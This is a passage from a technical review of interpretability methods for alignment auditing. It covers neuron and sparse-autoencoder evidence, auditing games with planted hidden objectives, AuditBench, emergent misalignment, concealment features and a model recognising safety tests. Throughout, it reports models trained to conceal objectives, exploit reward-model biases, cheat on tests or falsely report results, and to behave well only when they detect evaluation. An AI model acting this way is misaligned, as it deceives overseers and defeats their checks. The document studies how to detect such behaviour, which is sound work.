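The choice of text matters for the descriptions too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how well the Goodfire results hold on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), gibberish, and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. An auditor has good reason to ask the same, because harmful behaviour often appears on unusual inputs, and a neuron description that fits ten billion tokens of ordinary text may not fit the transcript under investigation.

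Even on ordinary text, a neuron's description fits its activations less well as they get weaker. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons scored about as well as learned features on an automated measure of interpretability when only the strongest activations were sampled, but noticeably worse when the sample covered the full range of strengths. One response is to write several descriptions of each neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses multiple AI agents to separate the patterns that activate a neuron, and its explanations predicted activations better than descriptions written in a single pass.

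### Reading a neuron by its output

Two inputs that look unrelated may activate a neuron for the same reason, and that reason may be visible only in what the neuron adds to the residual stream. This output is easier to study for neurons than for learned features, because w_down gives the exact direction that a neuron adds.

VocabProj, the method described earlier for translating a direction into words, ignores everything that later layers do to it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, includes their average effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces it, defines a matrix for each layer ℓ:

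J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The derivative measures how a small change in the residual stream at token t alters the final layer's activations at token t′, which is either the same token or a later one. E stands for the average over token positions and 1,000 prompts. The lens then converts a direction h into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Suppose a neuron adds the direction (1, 0), which the unembedding matrix W_U maps to "green", but later layers on average turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), which W_U maps to "grass". VocabProj would return "green" and the J-lens would return "grass".

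The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Averaging can also hide effects that depend on context, as with the "green" feature that mattered only for hex codes.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses the lens to judge neurons by what they contribute. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. In its example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name.

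This explains much about the neuron's inputs, but it doesn't make the neuron a good detector for either concept. An auditor who used it to detect hacking tools would keep getting false alarms from Bible study. The result also doesn't rule out neurons with two roles. It counts cases rather than neurons, so a few neurons could mix concepts often. A neuron could also add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when its activation is negative, so it would never add both at once.

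Shone and Dunlap also revisit the objection that models spread facts over many neurons. They confirm that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a reader can still follow how the model recalls it. Because so many neurons are involved, an auditor who ablates only one will often see no change, even when the model is using that neuron and its description is right.

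### Learned features that are copies of neurons

Neurons may also explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder weights and decoder direction both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of 13 published transcoders, these features typically made up about half of all activations but a small part of the dictionary.

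They then trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that recurred:

| Dictionary size | Features that recurred | Recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

At most sizes, more than half of the recurring features were copies of neurons. Nothing in the training directs a transcoder towards individual neurons, so this is evidence that neurons are natural units of the layer, at least for what a transcoder measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that even the largest dictionary found only about 22,000 recurring features, close to the number of neurons in the layer if each sign is counted separately (20,480). But fewer than half of those features match a neuron, so the two totals do not count the same units.

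Neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the agreement between a transcoder and the block it imitates. The researchers compared how each one's output changes when its input changes slightly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder and its neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while the other features scored about 0.05. In one type of transcoder, many of these other features had stayed close to their random starting weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the contributions of neuron features important to arithmetic cut accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

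Learned features still had an advantage with narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. For 76 per cent of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best learned feature contained the phrase at the right place, compared with almost none for neurons. In another case, the model represented "red" with three neurons that each also responded to other things, while the transcoder combined neurons into features that responded only to red. The researchers are not certain that the model itself uses such combinations as units. An auditor can still use them to look for leads, and "hiding a failed test" may well be a similarly narrow concept.

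### Detecting, steering and comparing models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work without further training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a given purpose, using the passages that most activate them, their automated descriptions and their J-lens words.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That limits their value as alarms, because an auditor needs labelled cases to measure any alarm's error rates and could use some of those cases to train a classifier. Neurons are more attractive when the auditor has enough labels to estimate error rates roughly but too few to train a classifier, or wants to search for a behaviour nobody has labelled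 yet.

Adding a neuron's output direction worked about as well for steering as trained methods did. As with learned features, this is evidence that the direction can control the model's behavior, but not that the model uses the direction in its own computation.

Neurons are most convenient for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. Fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture unchanged, so neuron 2760 in layer 28 of one model corresponds to neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the other, and the auditor doesn't need a crosscoder to match them. Each model also has its own activation for the neuron, whereas a crosscoder feature has a single activation shared by both models. If the base model has a "concealment" neuron and fine-tuning makes it fire during test reports, the comparison will show the change.

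Shone and Dunlap conclude from such comparisons that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training. They studied models with three kinds of deliberately induced flaw: backdoors, where a particular trigger sets off misbehaviour; emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general; and subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't seem to mention it. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and some of the methods used only the model's weights. The same post also uses neurons to examine models trained to forget hazardous knowledge.

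All of this requires access to the base model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a neuron with the same number in both models may not have the same function. Before treating a change in a neuron's activity as meaningful, the auditor should check that the neuron still responds to the same texts and adds roughly the same direction.

### What being part of the model proves

A neuron automatically passes the seed and dictionary-size tests because it involves no dictionary. It also has no reconstruction error, and no sparsity penalty has moved its cases to a narrower feature. An auditor who ablates a neuron removes something the model computed.

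Passing these tests is not evidence about what a neuron means, because the neurons in a transformer with random weights pass them too, for the same reason. A different explainer, a different collection of text or a lower activation threshold may also lead to a different description of the same neuron, just as it may for a learned feature.

A neuron's description therefore still has to predict new activations, including weak ones and near misses, and do so better than descriptions of random directions. A neuron used as an alarm needs measured error rates on the assistant's own traffic. To claim that a neuron reflects something general rather than a quirk of this network, an auditor has to look for it in other models. Gurnee and colleagues' results on GPT-2 suggest that most neurons have no consistent counterpart in other models.

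To explain a behaviour, an auditor has to ablate neurons on tasks where it occurs, usually several at once. Suppose the assistant falsely reports test results in 80 of 200 runs, and ablating the "concealment" neuron reduces that only to 74, which could be chance. The auditor traces the circuit behind the false reports and finds eleven more neurons with related descriptions. Ablating all twelve reduces the count to 35. If ablating twelve equally active neurons with unrelated descriptions leaves the count near 80, the auditor has good evidence that the group contributes to the false reports. The evidence that the group represents concealment still depends on the twelve descriptions, which the auditor has to test on text that wasn't used to choose the neurons.

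## How well has feature evidence exposed planted hidden behaviour?

The coding assistant's auditor can test an explanation in many ways but can't look up the right answer. To check whether their methods work, researchers therefore plant a flaw by training a model to misbehave in a known way, then give the model to investigators who don't know what the flaw is. Such a model is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. Because the researchers know the correct answer, they can count how often a method leads investigators to it. The tests of crosscoders and neurons on planted flaws used the same approach.

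### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind game with four teams of researchers. The planted flaw is based on a common training method, in which a chatbot learns to earn high scores from a reward model. The reward model is a second model that imitates human judgements of the chatbot's replies. It can make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes.

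The organisers invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these biases were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then also exploited the other five. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the model's belief that reward models score them highly, so the organisers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit to this objective.

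The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After an open investigation, the organisers showed them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and for other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams answered correctly, and the one that did not was the only team without access to the training data.

On the fastest team, one researcher found the key evidence in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder:

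1. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors".
2. The researcher looked through the features that were active on these prompts, and at the training texts on which those features fired most strongly.
3. One feature fired on passages about the biases of reward models.
4. Those passages led to the small part of the training data that had taught the model about the biases. With these documents, a team could get the full list by reading them or by asking the model what it knew about reward models.

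The researcher used the feature as a lead and relied only on input evidence. It didn't matter whether the feature caused any behaviour or would recur in another dictionary, because the documents contained the answer.

Anthropic found the planted documents equally well by using the same prompt as a query for semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query. The prompt and the documents both discuss unwanted behaviour in AI systems, so an ordinary search might be enough to find them. The success with features had at first astonished Anthropic because it seemed to show that features could extract knowledge the model was hiding.

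Access to the training data contributed more than the features did. All three successful teams found the planted documents, which was the key step. One team's failure without the data is little evidence of what other teams could achieve without it, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' ranking. It also notes that a real flaw may not trace back to a small set of documents.

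Features did better than search when the investigation started from a strange behaviour. Suppose an auditor wants to know why the model puts chocolate in an omelette. A search of the training data for similar text returns other recipes, but the features active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model biases as well as some for cooking. When Anthropic's researchers switched the bias features on and off, they found that these features caused the model to add the chocolate. This is evidence for an explanation, because the intervention changed a behaviour that the model already showed. However, the researchers obtained this evidence after the game, when they knew what to look for.

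*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a public copy of the flawed model, built from Llama 3.3 70B. Two ways of sampling text outside the assistant's usual role had exposed the original model's knowledge of reward-model biases in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples, but they almost never worked on the copy.

The researchers then applied a public dictionary trained on the unmodified Llama and examined the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's replies. One of them, feature 30277, fired on the words where the model exploited a bias, such as needless decimal places, film recommendations and appeals to vote. It also fired on the planted documents. In the unmodified Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, with some text about machine learning, so a label written from ordinary text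 would have given an auditor little reason to look at it. The connection to the biases was visible in the audited model's own transcripts. The researchers don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that had not been told the answer.

### AuditBench

Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know what was hidden. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 56 models in *AuditBench*.

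Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The researchers planted the behaviour by training the model either on transcripts that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method shows the model only evasive replies, while the stronger one, called KTO, also penalises confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

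The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations. One configuration offered only ordinary chat, and the other 12 each added one tool.

Black-box tools work with the model's inputs and outputs. Prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words, user sampling has it write the user's message, and text completion has it continue a text outside the chat format. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a second model writes many varied prompts for the agent. White-box tools read or change the activations. The following results are averages over all 56 models:

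| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. Each model was run on 50 fixed prompts, and the 50 strongest features were taken at every token. A language model then discarded syntax features, as well as tokens whose features had no common theme. The agent received the remaining features as a list of labels.

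This tested input-based labels on generic prompts. The agent could not choose new prompts for the autoencoder or steer the model with a suspicious feature, so it could not run the kind of experiment that linked the bias features to the chocolate omelette. The fixed prompts were also unlikely to bring out a behaviour that depends on context. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally, and no white-box tool helped expose it. User sampling did expose it, because the model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic.

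Features helped most visibly with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with the autoencoder, because the feature list included labels about AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about specific policies. But activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools in 15 each. Sheshadri and colleagues selected this case to show a tool making a difference, so it is weak evidence of how often features help.

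The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. In models trained on documents and given the milder protection against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference in models trained on transcripts with the same protection, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points in models with the stronger protection. In the hardest group, which combined transcripts with the stronger protection, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

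### Good evidence that an investigator cannot use

Sheshadri and colleagues also evaluated each tool without the investigation. In one test, they gave the tool's output to a language model and asked for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge that had been told the hidden behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Several tools that did well in these tests failed to help the agent. They call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

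The model that cheats on tests, which resembles the invented coding assistant, is a good example. One of its active features was labelled as input and output formats for competitive programming problems. That label clearly points towards the flaw if you already know what the flaw is. The agent saw the label and asked general questions about puzzles and code, but it never set an impossible task to see whether the model would fake a solution.

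The agent never used plain text completion, a useful tool, in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it from better ideas. For example, steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those. More capable agents may need less help, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve.

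The gap affects how we should read many published case studies of features. A researcher who knows that a model cheats on tests will find a feature about programming problems convincing. An auditor who doesn't know has to pick that feature out of a long list in which dozens of other labels look equally relevant. A fair test of whether features are useful leads has to count how many wrong leads the auditor follows before reaching the right one.

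### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause of a behaviour they already knew about. In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad data in one narrow area can make it misbehave more generally. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank in response to a question about making money quickly.

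Researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning. Using 44 prompts that bring out the misbehaviour, they ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each one. They found ten features that strongly increased misbehaviour when added to the original model and reduced it when subtracted from the fine-tuned models, with at most 10 per cent of replies becoming incoherent.

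The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

Each feature's number is its rank by activation increase. The toxic persona feature is number 10, and the other nine are 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. None of the top nine is among the final ten. Activation change was good enough to reduce 2.1 million candidates to 1,000, but steering was needed to find the ones that mattered.

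Subtracting the features reduced misbehaviour that the fine-tuned models showed without any steering. This is better evidence that the features help explain the misbehaviour than the experiment with desperation features, where the unsteered model refused to misbehave. But unlike ablation, subtracting a fixed amount of a direction at every token can push the activations past the point where the feature is absent and suppress the behaviour in some other way. No single feature explains the whole change, either. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern from any one feature.

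Wang and colleagues also tested the toxic persona feature as a warning sign of misalignment. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones they examined. They also varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. When only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, the feature's activation rose substantially, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health advice data and 75 per cent of the code data.

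They describe this as a possible early warning. Each mixture produced a separate model, so "early" here means that a smaller share of bad data triggers the warning. An alarm at 5 per cent is right only if that model has a fault the test missed. This is plausible because the feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the same test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests.

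*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active after the bad training. Adding single features to aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and steering misaligned models brought their rates back to near the original levels. The researchers also searched a million web documents for texts associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The conclusion holds across models, which is more useful to an auditor than a match between individual features.

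Ranking features by how much their activation increases can miss those that fine-tuning has suppressed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The first on the list is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and on web pages it responds to explanatory text. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1 per cent of replies incoherent. But many of the features that restored good behaviour in this way had only a limited ability to cause misbehaviour when subtracted from the original model, so losing one of them is apparently not enough to cause misalignment.

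Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy audit. They knew the behaviour in advance, could reproduce it at will, and compared models before and after a short, narrow period of training. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal the misbehaviour, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. However, the steering step needs a grader designed to detect the particular misbehaviour.

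### Choosing features by their estimated effect

After fine-tuning, a feature can become much more active without affecting the behaviour, or barely change and still have a large effect on it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) therefore selects features by their estimated effect, using a form of the gradient attribution described earlier. The method needs only one model, provided that the model misbehaves in only some of its responses to the same prompt.

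Let a be the model's activations at one token of the prompt, ā the average activations over many prompts, and d_i the direction of feature i. The loss of a completion is low when the model considers that completion likely, and g is the gradient of this loss with respect to a. If the researchers replaced the amount of d_i in the activations with its average amount, the loss would rise by approximately

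δ_i = −(g · d_i) ((a − ā) · d_i)

A positive δ_i means the direction makes the completion more likely. The researchers calculate δ_i for a bad completion, subtract its value for a good completion of the same prompt, and average the difference over tokens and prompts.

Because both completions follow the same prompt, the activations at the prompt's tokens are identical. The difference is therefore

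Δ_i = −((g_bad − g_good) · d_i) ((a − ā) · d_i)

Only the gradients differ. Comparing activations on the prompt before a good reply and before a bad one would find nothing, because they are the same activations. The following made-up numbers show how the method treats two features:

| | Amount above average | Gradient, bad reply | Gradient, good reply | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 − (−0.3) = 1.8 |
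| Feature Q | 10 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Feature Q is much more active than feature P, but it makes both replies more likely, so it doesn't favour the bad reply. If fine-tuning had raised Q from 0 to 10 and P only from 2.5 to 3, a ranking by activation change would put Q far above P.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the two methods on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They used 35 pairs of replies and took the 100 highest-ranked features from each method. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second case, which used 148 pairs of replies from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They also report the typical range of effects from steering with random features, which is one of the controls a causal claim needs.

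The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and unwanted validation by 40 per cent, more than any other feature on either list. The feature, which the researchers named "provocative", fires on heated political commentary, and the words it promotes most include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". An auditor who searched the labels for flattery or dishonesty would probably have missed it.

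The formula measures how much of the decoder direction is present in the activations and does not use the encoder, so a direction can score highly even when its feature is not firing. Like any gradient attribution, the score is also only an estimate, and the researchers checked the selected features by steering.

Attribution doesn't replace activation change in an audit, because it needs examples of the bad behaviour and of acceptable replies to the same prompts. An auditor can therefore use it to explain a known flaw but not to discover an unknown one. Activation change requires two models to compare, but an auditor can use it to find candidate features before anyone knows what the flaw is.

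### Forty-three features for concealment

The closest published counterpart to the invented "concealment" feature is in *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small study by the independent researcher James Hoffend. It uses the public copy of the auditing-game model and 3,573 pairs of replies from that model's training data. In each pair, one reply hides the model's objective and the other admits it.

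Hoffend ran the model on each reply without the rest of the conversation, averaged the activations over all its tokens, and used a public dictionary to convert the average into features. With 65,536 features to test, some will differ between the two groups by chance. Hoffend therefore counted only features with a p-value below 0.05/65,536, or about 0.0000008, and reports that 43 were more active on the concealing replies. (One of the five listed as examples, with a p-value of 0.0000045, misses that threshold.)

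With so many replies, even a small difference can pass such a strict test. The lowest p-value among the examples, for feature 6725, corresponds to a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. On its own, this feature would be a very poor detector of concealment. If its activations followed a bell curve, it would be more active on a random concealing reply than on a random confessing one about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

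Feature 6725 often fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and feature 53054 often fires on replies that begin by praising the question. Both patterns are typical of evasive replies, but they are also patterns of wording. Hoffend checked how much the wording contributes by running the unmodified Llama on the same replies. That model has no hidden objective of pleasing reward models, so any difference it shows must come from the text.

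In a follow-up, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend repeated the measurement at three stages of the flawed model's training. The table combines results from the two posts. Positive numbers mean the feature is more active on concealing replies.

| Feature | Unmodified Llama | After the planted documents | After training to exploit biases | After training to resist questioning |
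|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

For feature 53054, the unmodified model already shows half of the final difference, and for feature 57634 it shows more than the final model does. Without the comparison to the unmodified model, both features would have looked like signs of concealment. The difference for feature 33404 comes from training, but it was largest before the model had learned to exploit the biases or resist questions about them. Hoffend suggests the feature may be a crude "hide this" signal, but no experiment has tested this.

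The follow-up concludes that features 53054 and 6725 emerged only when the model learned to resist questioning. That fits 6725 fairly well, but 53054 already distinguished the replies in the unmodified model. For 53054, the last stage of training seems to have restored and strengthened a difference that the earlier stages had removed.

Hoffend makes no causal claim, and the design could not support one. The model processed existing replies, so the experiment measured how its features respond to concealing text rather than what they do when the model itself conceals something. Hoffend also averaged the activations before converting them into features, whereas the dictionary normally converts one token at a time. The differences disappeared when Hoffend averaged over the whole conversation.

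A causal test would ablate the candidate features while the flawed model answers questions about its objective. If the model started to reveal the objective, and ablating similar features had no such effect, the candidates would contribute to concealment. If its answers lost the stock phrases and compliments but still didn't reveal the objective, the candidates would affect only its style.

### How closely do planted flaws resemble real ones?

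Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning a finished model on a few thousand examples that all concern the same behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences (2025)* studies 33 model organisms whose flaws include false beliefs, bad medical advice and a secret word. Amplifying the average difference between the activations of the flawed and original models often reveals what the training was about. Mixing unrelated examples into the training data makes this less effective. A flaw that arose during long and varied training might leave a much fainter trace.

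In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. The most realistic method included the quirk examples in the model's original post-training instead of adding a separate stage at the end.

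Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles, steering and two methods of translating activations into words on 61 models. The results varied greatly with how they had planted the quirk. No training method consistently produced the most readable models, but the realistic method often produced less readable ones. New models that learned the quirk from another model's replies were usually much harder even than those to read. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. All the models had about a billion parameters, so features might do better in larger ones.

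Planting a flaw can also have accidental effects, which an auditor might detect instead of the flaw itself. In the first version of AuditBench, an error in the training data taught some models to write the user's next message after their own reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found such messages in 20.3 per cent of the transcripts they scanned, almost all from models with the stronger protection against confession. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

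Every model in AuditBench has a flaw, and the agent may make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. The benchmark therefore measures how often a method finds a flaw, but not how often it would produce a false accusation against a sound model. In another blind game, Anthropic included two benign models alongside three trained to sabotage work in some situations. Including benign models allows false accusations to count against a method too.

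Some planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers train the model to resist questioning. Others are easy to find without feature evidence. *Pando (2026)* points out that benchmarks such as AuditBench don't limit the number of questions an auditor may ask, so the auditor can often get the hidden information directly from the model. That makes it hard to tell what the internal evidence added.

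Planted deception raises a further doubt, because the trained behaviour may not be real deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs (2025)* argues that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions rather than its beliefs, so a model trained to lie may have learned a reflex instead of a strategy. If the auditor trained a copy of the coding assistant to write "all tests pass" after every task, the copy might write the phrase without representing that the claim was false. A "concealment" feature that stayed inactive would not necessarily have failed, because there might be no concealment to detect.

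*Would this change your answer? (2026)* says it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours also help find natural ones. The auditor can at least plant the same flaw in several ways. Suppose a short final stage of training teaches ten copies of the assistant to hide failed tests, and features expose nine of them. In another ten copies, the auditor scatters the same examples throughout later training, and features expose only two. The second result is probably the better guide to how well features would expose a flaw that nobody planted, although those copies also learned from examples written to teach the flaw.

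## How are features used as evidence about released models?

When researchers audit a model before its release, no organiser can tell them afterwards whether their explanation was right. Anthropic describes several such audits in its investigations of incidents and in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

Anthropic's researchers typically start with a transcript in which the model behaved worryingly, look for important features that were active in it, and use those features to monitor other transcripts. Der, Kamath and Thompson, writing in the same issue of *Circuits Updates* as Goel and colleagues, call this process unwieldy because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax. They instead trained an autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole turn. In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below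 100 without a 9. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But when it had to pick which of ten turns the features came from, it was right 74 per cent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 per cent with ordinary ones.

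### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

In 2025 Anthropic investigated whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them. As training progressed, the model's outputs more often included remarks that it was being tested, and harmful behaviour rarely follows such remarks. Evaluators can discard transcripts with these remarks, but that doesn't help if the model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

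The method, described in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, was a form of model diffing. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of one training snapshot and checked that it reconstructed activations from other snapshots about equally well. They then measured which features had become more active between an early snapshot and the final model. On several sets of misalignment tests, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had increased most. For one set, made up of invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave ("honeypots"), the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the features could not simply be responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

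They labelled features by the texts that activated them and the tokens they promoted. A language model wrote most of the labels, but people wrote those of the four features that the team chose to pursue:

- "fake or suspicious content", which promotes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious"
- "fictional content and entities"
- "machine-generated text"
- "rationalism and AI safety"

The investigators chose from lists that also included features for colons in data files and fragments of words. A feature for sexual roleplay was at the top of the list for financial crimes. An investigator with a different suspicion could have chosen other features. Feature activations barely changed on ordinary documents, which suggests that the increase was not a general drift.

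For the causal test, the researchers added six more features and four directions that did not come from the autoencoder. They calculated each of the four directions by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each of the 14 directions at every token.

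| Test set | Replies that mention testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. As a control, the researchers steered away from ten random features at the same strength. This had a smaller effect on mentions of testing and produced no misaligned actions. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the honeypot result, because several of the 14 directions produced misaligned actions. If only one had, chance could easily have explained it, since there were only ten random features to compare against. The sabotage result is much weaker, because one misaligned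 action in 50 is hard to distinguish from none.

Suppressing random features as a control can't show that the model misbehaves because it no longer recognises the test. The "fake or suspicious content" feature also promotes the word "fraud", and many honeypots involve destroying evidence or falsifying records. Suppressing this feature might therefore make the model worse at noticing fraud, whether or not it recognises the test. The directions derived from pairs of prompts are evidence against this explanation, because those prompts mention neither fraud nor ethics and suppressing some of the directions also led to misbehaviour. Anthropic still can't rule out that its directions mix the recognition of tests with a tendency to behave well. A stricter control would suppress similar features, such as one for fraud in news reports or the one for cautious refusals that ranked second on the honeypot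 list.

Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. After steering, it deleted them while doing its routine tasks and never discussed whether it should. The unsteered model usually does discuss such a choice when it misbehaves. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have slipped into carrying out every available action, or that its reasoning may have got worse. The researchers excluded garbled replies, but they had tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect without obvious damage.

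To find out whether the features mattered without steering, the researchers sampled ten replies to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot, because the final model mentioned testing too often. Among replies that did not mention testing, the activations of the four features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, and activations from the prompts alone predicted it even less well. The features therefore account for little of the variation from one reply to the next. This doesn't contradict the steering result, because a feature that is about equally active on every honeypot could reduce misbehaviour on all of them without predicting which replies still misbehave.

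Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. Even under Anthropic's most effective interventions, the final model misbehaved no more than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions on about 11 per cent of the honeypots. The steered model mostly followed harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own.

This conclusion has support from activating texts, promoted tokens, interventions with a random control, and a weak association in unsteered replies. Anthropic doesn't report training a second dictionary with another seed or size, or looking for the features in a separately trained model. The directions from pairs of prompts partly make up for this because they don't depend on a dictionary. A claim about one model also doesn't require the features to appear in other models. The most important missing evidence is the comparison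 with look-alikes.

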